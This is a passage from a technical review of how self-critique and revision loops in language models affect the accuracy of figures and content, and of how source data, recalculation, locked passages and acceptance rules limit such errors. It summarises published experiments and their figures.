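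GPT 5.4 was the best of the alternatives. Its rank correlation with the parser scores was 0.634, but many of the documents were easy to score because they had come back nearly empty or far too long. Among the roughly 4,600 whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation fell to 0.474. Its square, 0.22, is the basis for the paper's claim that general measures captured at most 25% of the variance in the parser scores. On the full sample, GPT 5.4 captured about 40%.

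The text overlap measure penalised harmless changes of wording or format, while the LLM judges and embeddings gave high scores to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors. The second fault is worse for data fidelity, because a loop that relies on such a judge will keep the damaged version.

The comparison treats the parsers as correct, but no humans scored the same documents, so parser errors could explain some of the disagreement. The judge also had to give a single score from 0 to 100 for a document of several thousand tokens. A judge that compared one ledger entry at a time might do much better, though code can do that job with less compute once a parser exists.

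### Repeated reflection without new information

DELEGATE-52 gives the model a definite task each time. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a small experiment in which the instruction was only to improve the previous answer. It ran 144 sequences of ten rounds each with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Half the sequences were pure self-critique, and the other half included one outside check, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, in the third round.

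Without the outside check, the models changed their answers less and less. The average edit distance between successive versions (the share of the text that differs) fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or declined slightly. The models kept rephrasing their answers, but the wrong ones tended to stay wrong. After the outside check, the edit distance rose by 28%.

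This is weak evidence about data fidelity. Edit distance measures wording, so changing "46.2" to "42.6" barely raises it, while a harmless paraphrase raises it a lot. Its rise after the check shows that new information led to more rewriting, but DeVilling does not report that the answers became more accurate. In the rounds without a check, the prompt also told the models not to add new information, which alone would have limited the changes. All three models were small and are now old.

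The models' output stabilized in this experiment, while the models in DELEGATE-52 kept losing content, probably because the instructions differed. DeVilling repeated one request, much like the single-task relays, in which GPT 5.4 lost little after the first few round trips. Repetition does not guarantee stability, since the bug-fixing loops cycled between working and broken code. But a critic that raises a different complaint every round gives the reviser a new task each time, and the DELEGATE-52 results suggest that this is riskier for the data.

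### Verification loops

In May 2026 the researchers responded to discussion of their paper with Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human oversight, and reported losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, but less than 1% for Python. They wrote that current production systems can mitigate the loss through "verification loops, orchestration, and domain-specific tooling".

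Microsoft offered no data for that statement. No one seems to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with verification loops, or with newer models such as GPT-6-astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models would probably score higher, given that GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

The claim is still plausible. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) defines a verification loop as four steps: carry out the action, observe the result by a separate route, compare it with the intended one, and correct any discrepancy. For the Hack Club ledger, a program could count the entries and add up the amounts before and after the split. This check would catch a dropped payment or a changed amount, but it would miss a swap between two payees.

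Sparse, severe errors are good targets for an automated check. GPT 5.4's score drops totaled 32.7 points per run on average, slightly more than its net loss because scores sometimes recovered. Critical failures accounted for 26.4 of those points. If a program had caught every critical failure and the model had then redone the edit without one, only about 6 points of loss would have remained. In practice more would remain, because a real check would miss some failures and some retries would fail too.

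The closest test of the mechanism comes from web accessibility. The system in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) accepts a change to a page's styling only if an automated audit finds fewer violations than before and no new type of violation. Otherwise it restores the page and tries again, with a limit of three attempts. In a trial, it rejected all 126 harmful changes and left every page byte-for-byte identical to the original. However, a simple program had generated those changes to be harmful, and no language model was involved. The trial shows that the system can reject a harmful edit that its audit detects, but not how many of a model's own errors the audit would detect.

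## Source data, tools and acceptance rules in the loop

The web-accessibility system restores the old page whenever a change fails its audit. This is the strongest of five safeguards that developers can add to self-critique. The table lists them from most to least reliant on the model's judgement.

| Addition | What it catches or prevents in the revenue example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
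| Show the critic the source data | Revenue misread as $42.6 million | The critic misreads the table, or the reviser adds an error after the critique |
| Recalculate figures with code | A margin fall of "0.5%", when the table gives 4% | "Margin" replaces "operating margin" |
| Restrict edits to named passages | Loss of "in 2025" and "to 11.9%" | An error inside a locked passage survives |
| Fill in numbers after the prose is written | "Percentage points" turning into "%" | The text has "rose" where the margin fell |
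| Reject any revision that fails a check | The whole faulty revision | Any error that the check does not cover |

**Source data.** A critic that has the source table can detect that revenue of $42.6 million should be $46.2 million. But in the original example the draft was right, and the reviser introduced the errors after the critique. The critic must also check the revision against the table to catch those errors.

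A recalculation check uses code to work out revenue growth and the change in margin, then compares them with the text. The inputs must come from the table. If the code took 2025 revenue from the draft, "Revenue rose 1.9% to $42.6 million" would pass even if $42.6 million were wrong, because 42.6 is 1.9% more than 41.8. The check also requires extracting each number, its unit and its subject from the sentence, and a model can make mistakes in that step.

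**Restricted edits.** A program can lock "rose 10.5% to $46.2 million in 2025" and "operating margin fell 0.5 percentage points to 11.9%" so that the reviser can change only the words around them. The reviser can still split the dense sentence in two. The program has to enforce the lock, because instructions alone are weaker. Models prompted to use only approved evidence still removed hedges, and the separate reviser for research reports still lost content. The program should check the figures before locking them.

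In **late filling**, the model writes "Revenue rose {revenue growth 2025} to {revenue 2025}", and a program replaces each placeholder with the value and unit from the table. The reviser works on the version with placeholders, so it never handles the digits. It can still choose the wrong placeholder or delete one, though a program can easily detect a deletion. Few studies have directly tested locked passages or late filling in critique-and-revise loops. The closest result is the configuration-file experiment, in which code inserted every value correctly but did not have to choose which value to insert.

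An acceptance rule tests the finished revision and restores the previous version if any test fails. It would reject "margin fell 0.5%" and keep the accurate but dense draft. But if each figure independently has a 1% chance of being damaged, a rule applied to whole documents would reject about a third of 40-figure reports and discard every improvement in them. A rule applied to each sentence would reject only about 2% of sentences, assuming two figures in each.

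Using outside information in a critique dates back at least to CRITIC, a method Gou and colleagues published in 2023. In CRITIC, a model checks its output with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, then revises it based on the results. Later experiments show more clearly how much each part of such a loop contributes.

### Summaries corrected against the article

*Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) tested a loop in which both the critic and the reviser had the source data. The drafts were summaries of news articles, written by older systems that made many mistakes. A model scored each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the article. If the score was below 5, the same model edited the summary in a separate session and scored it again, for up to five rounds.

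The table shows average scores on one of the test collections. QAFactEval generates questions from a summary and tests whether the article gives the same answers. DAE estimates whether the article implies what the summary states. Higher scores are better on both.

| Version of the summary | QAFactEval | DAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| CompEdit, which deletes unsupported names | 2.05 | 0.71 |
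| A model trained on human corrections | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Loop with Mixtral 8x7B | 2.33 | 0.78 |
| Loop with Llama 3.3 70B | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| Human correction | 2.55 | 0.91 |

The loop clearly improved the summaries on both measures. The comparison with human correction is less certain, since Llama scored higher than the humans on one measure and lower on the other. The paper also reports an "editing success rate" of 98.75% for Llama, but this is the share of faulty summaries that the model changed, whether or not it corrected them.

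The results from human judges were more modest. After GPT-4 edited the summaries with the best prompt, the judges found 203 of 292 (70%) consistent with the article. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of these were consistent before editing, so the repair rate is unknown. In a smaller test on 100 summaries, the average consistency rating rose from 3.47 to 3.73.

Even with access to the article, the loop sometimes made a summary less accurate. In a summary about a bill on Russian passports, the editor changed the wrong part in the first round and added a claim about a "brown threat". It then spent two rounds trying to fix that addition, and the QAFactEval score fell from 3.86 to 1.53. The critic approved the final version.

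Even in the paper's example of success, the final summary, after four rounds, does not mention the football club Leyton Orient, which the original summary was about. Its QAFactEval score still rose from 0 to 2.45, because the measure tests what a summary contains and does not penalise this kind of omission. A loop for financial reports would need a separate check for completeness.

Showing a model more of each source can also improve fidelity. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write cited briefs on 63 research questions. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%, according to an automatic checker. Repairing the briefs afterwards also raised that share, but the repaired briefs cited fewer of the relevant papers. On a score that combined support with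 coverage, no repair beat the unrepaired draft. For a report, giving the writer the full table at the start is probably better than relying on a critic to find errors later.

### The same critic with different revisers

*ShowTable* (Liu, Bao et al., 2025) applies the loop to infographics. An image model draws a graphic from a table of data. GPT-5 then compares the graphic with the table and writes instructions for correcting it, and an image editor carries them out. The loop runs for up to three rounds and stops early if GPT-5 accepts the graphic.

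The benchmark has 800 tables. To measure data accuracy, a model lists missing and wrong data points in each graphic, and a formula turns the number of errors into a score from 0 to 100. Reference graphics that people had checked scored 97.7, so the scorer seems to raise few false alarms. Liu and colleagues compared three image editors, all starting from the same graphics and all with GPT-5 as the critic:

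| Image editor | No revision | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 51.2 | 45.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with extra training | 51.2 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.4 |
| Wan2.5 | 51.2 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 64.2 |

Revision lowered data accuracy by 8.6 points with the standard Qwen editor and raised it by 13 points with Wan2.5. The critic had the source data in every case, so the difference must come mainly from how well each editor carried out the instructions. The weakest editor lowered the graphics' score with either critic, from 51.2 before revision to 43.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.7 with Qwen3-VL.

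Several of the researchers worked at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and all the editors in the table are Alibaba models, including one the researchers trained themselves. This is a reason to be careful about the size of the gains, but it makes the losses with the standard editor more credible, since the researchers had no interest in exaggerating them.

Editing an image is harder than editing a sentence because an image model may redraw the labels next to a number it changes, while a text reviser can replace "42.6" with "46.2" and leave the rest as it was. The levels therefore do not apply to text, but a developer who tests only the critic could make the same mistake with text or images.

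### Recalculation in a commercial spreadsheet agent

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* separates the effect of recalculation from that of the rest of a commercial system. The researchers work for Leni, the company that makes the system, but they report results that hurt their case. For example, they correct an earlier company score on another benchmark from 77.6% to 75.2%.

The test had 400 spreadsheet tasks, and a task passed only if every cell in the answer area was right:

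| Setup | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 321 (80.25%) |
| With Leni's prompt and software | 359 (89.75%) |
| With the recalculation loop as well | 365 (91.25%) |

Most of the gain came from the prompt and software. Exactly how much is uncertain, because the score for Opus alone comes from a public leaderboard, not a run under the same conditions. The evidence for the last six tasks is firmer, because the researchers could see the loop correct each one within a single run.

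In the loop, Opus edits the workbook with a software library that writes formulas but does not compute them. LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, recalculates every formula, and another program reads the values back. A small model trained for the job compares them with the user's request. If it reports a discrepancy, Opus corrects the workbook. The loop runs at most twice.

Of the 397 workbooks that went through the loop, 40 contained errors. The small model flagged eight of these and none of the 357 correct workbooks, so the critic's precision was 100% and its recall was 20%. Opus repaired six of the eight, giving the loop a repair rate of 6/40, or 15%. The true false-alarm rate could still be close to 1%, but even if every false alarm led to damage, the loop would break even at a starting accuracy of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.01), or about 94%. The workbooks started at 90%, so the loop was very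 likely to help.

Recalculation shows the value a formula produces but can't show whether the formula is the right one. If a growth formula mistakenly divides 2025 revenue by 2023 revenue, LibreOffice will still calculate the result correctly. The researchers have not classified the 32 missed errors, so it is unclear how many were wrong formulas of this kind and how many were visible in the values. They estimate that better detection could add up to 8 points, and better correction of the flagged errors only 0.5.

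They also had Opus check its own workbooks, and it rescued two tasks, compared with six for the small model. They attribute this to the small model's independence and specialised training. The evidence is thin because each version was run only once. Even if the small model also rescued both of the tasks that Opus did, it would lead by four tasks to none, which gives p = 0.125. They also didn't test a different large model as the checker, so independence and training could each explain the result.

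### Averages in an acceptance rule

An acceptance rule can judge a revision by an overall score or by separate tests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Iterative Refinement for Chart-to-Code Generation via Structured Instruction*, used an overall score. In their task, a model sees a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. In each round:

1. A program runs the code and draws the chart.
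2. The model describes how this chart differs from the reference.
3. The model rewrites the code.
4. A program draws the new chart and measures its distance from the reference.
5. The new code replaces the old only if the distance has fallen.

The distance is a weighted average of several measures of image similarity. The loop stops after a set number of consecutive failures.

With GPT-4o on 132 charts, the method scored 6.56 out of 10 for overall quality, compared with 5.61 for code written in a single pass. GPT-4o also did the scoring, but a simple pixel comparison improved too. The layout score rose from 0.89 to 0.95, while the colour score fell from 0.74 to 0.68. The revisions may not have caused the fall in colour, because the loop's first draft differed from the single-pass code in also using a written description of the chart. The rule would not have prevented the fall, though, because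 an average can improve while one part gets worse.

The same weakness would matter more in a financial report. Suppose a rule gives equal weight to clarity and accuracy, and a revision that introduces a wrong figure raises clarity from 6 to 9 but lowers accuracy from 10 to 8. The average rises from 8 to 8.5, so the revision is accepted. Accuracy should be a requirement for every revision, and clarity should be used only to choose among the versions that meet it.

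### What the web-repair guarantee covers

*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* has a stricter rule, which accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of violations and adds no new type of violation. The researchers designed the rule after testing unchecked edits, which improved 24 pages and made 20 worse in 100 trials with five small models.

The test of the rule used 42 pages, 30 with planted violations and 12 without. The audit found all 57 planted violations and raised no false alarms on the clean pages. A program that supplied the known fixes repaired all 30 faulty pages, so the rule can accept correct fixes. The rule also rejected 126 harmful changes, but these were three attempts on each of the 42 pages, so they are less varied evidence than changes to 126 different pages would be.

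The paper's claim that regression on the automated checks is impossible holds for the total number of violations, but individual elements can still get worse. Suppose a page has three pieces of low-contrast text and one button that is too small. An edit that fixes two of the contrast problems but makes another button too small lowers the total from four to three and adds no new type of violation, so the rule accepts it. A rule that counted wrong figures in a report would also accept a revision that corrected two figures and introduced an error in another. To protect the figures that were already right, the rule has to test each of them.

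The guarantee also covers only what the audit's seven automated checks measure. The same researchers had scored pages by hand on 18 criteria, including whether the arrangement of the content helps readers find their way. An edit could therefore pass the audit even if it made the arrangement worse.

A suitable rule for the revenue text would have four conditions:

- Every required figure is present.
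- Each figure matches the table in value, unit, referent and period.
- No figure that was right in the draft is wrong in the revision.
- The revision contains no number that the table does not support.

"Revenue rose 10.5% to $46.2 million in 2025 because of the new pricing policy" could meet all four. The figures are right, but nothing in the table supports the explanation.

### Exact feedback and imperfect revision

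A check that finds every error helps only if the reviser can fix them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated that ability in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by giving 19 models complete and correct feedback. The models wrote short texts under constraints that a program could check, such as an exact word count with certain words retained, or a set number of sentences without certain words. After each attempt, the program reported every remaining violation. The models had up to eight revisions on each of 480 cases for three types of constraint.

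On average, the models met all the constraints in 55.5% of cases. That average hides a wide range, and 12 of the 19 were open models that the researchers ran themselves, most of them small. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, so the paper's title no longer describes the strongest models when they have eight attempts. With fewer attempts it still does, as the results for exact word counts show (percentage of cases solved so far):

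| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 3 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 84.3 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 84.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 63.9 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 41.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 30.0 |

After one revision, the two best models still failed in more than half the cases, although the feedback had told them exactly how many words to add or remove. The differences between models did not come from the first drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts written by Llama, Llama succeeded in 76% of cases and Qwen in 17%.

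In 85% of the failed word-count runs, the model reproduced one of its earlier drafts exactly. Removing the earlier conversation helped two models produce something new, but raised their final success by only 5 to 11 points. Extra rounds also helped little. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 of the failed runs, all with open models, for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded. A loop therefore needs a limit on rounds and a safe version to return to. If a draft repeats exactly, the program can stop at once.

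Correcting a figure should be easier than reaching a word count, because "replace $42.6 million with $46.2 million" gives the reviser the exact text, while "remove seven words" leaves it to choose which ones. The study did not test source figures, so it gives no rate for such corrections. Its word-count task also required keeping certain words, which is closer to a critic asking for a shorter report that keeps all its numbers.

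### Planning and delivery

A system with a critique step may outperform a single pass for reasons other than the critique. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on data preparation, which means turning raw files into tables ready for analysis. The model first wrote a short plan with the goals, likely input files and topics to cover, then did the work and submitted an answer. A model reviewed the answer, an automatic check tested its format, and a failed review led to another attempt.

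The average score rose from 0.71 without these steps to 0.90 with them, over 39 combinations of task and prompt with three runs each. Chen and Arifuzzaman divided the gain of about 0.18 as follows:

| Source of the change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Planning | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers with a harmless formatting fault | +0.087 |
| Review and retry | +0.011 |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 |

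Almost half the gain came from no longer rejecting acceptable answers that the model had wrapped in one extra layer of formatting. That share is uncertain because many of the original outputs were too large to keep and rescore. The retry's small contribution makes sense because the reviewer saw the submitted answer and the format check but ran no tests on the data, so it had little outside information about the values.

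Planning also helped the model state qualifications, such as that a dataset covered only part of a period. It gave 90% of the expected ones, up from 74%. A model that looks for these limits before writing can include them in the first draft, which leaves fewer for the critic to find. However, the evidence for this gain comes from one model, and two weaker models gained nothing from the same procedure.

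### Cost and the case for leaving a draft alone

In the data-preparation study, runs with the extra steps used 1.36 times as many tokens on average. Haiku with those steps still used fewer tokens than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without them (370,000 versus 500,000 per task) and scored higher (0.90 versus 0.82). Leni estimates that each call to its small checking model costs about a tenth as much as a call to the large one, but it has not published how much time the loop adds.

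Repeated critique by a large model can require far more computation. In the summary experiment, the Llama loop ran for 32 hours on four graphics processors, while CompEdit took 1.3 hours on one. The loop therefore used about 100 times as much processor time, though CompEdit changed only 6% of the summaries. Code that compares a few figures with a table takes almost no processor time to run. The effort goes into writing the code and updating it when the reports change, so it makes most sense for reports that a company produces repeatedly in the same form.

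Running that check before any critique can also avoid unnecessary revision. If every figure in the draft is right, another round can only leave the figures unchanged or make them worse. The web-repair loop rejected every edit to its 12 clean pages because a page with no violations cannot do better on the audit.

A draft with correct figures can still need work. If the revenue sentence is too dense for its readers, the reviser can rewrite it with the data phrases locked, and the program can restore the original draft if the revision fails its checks.
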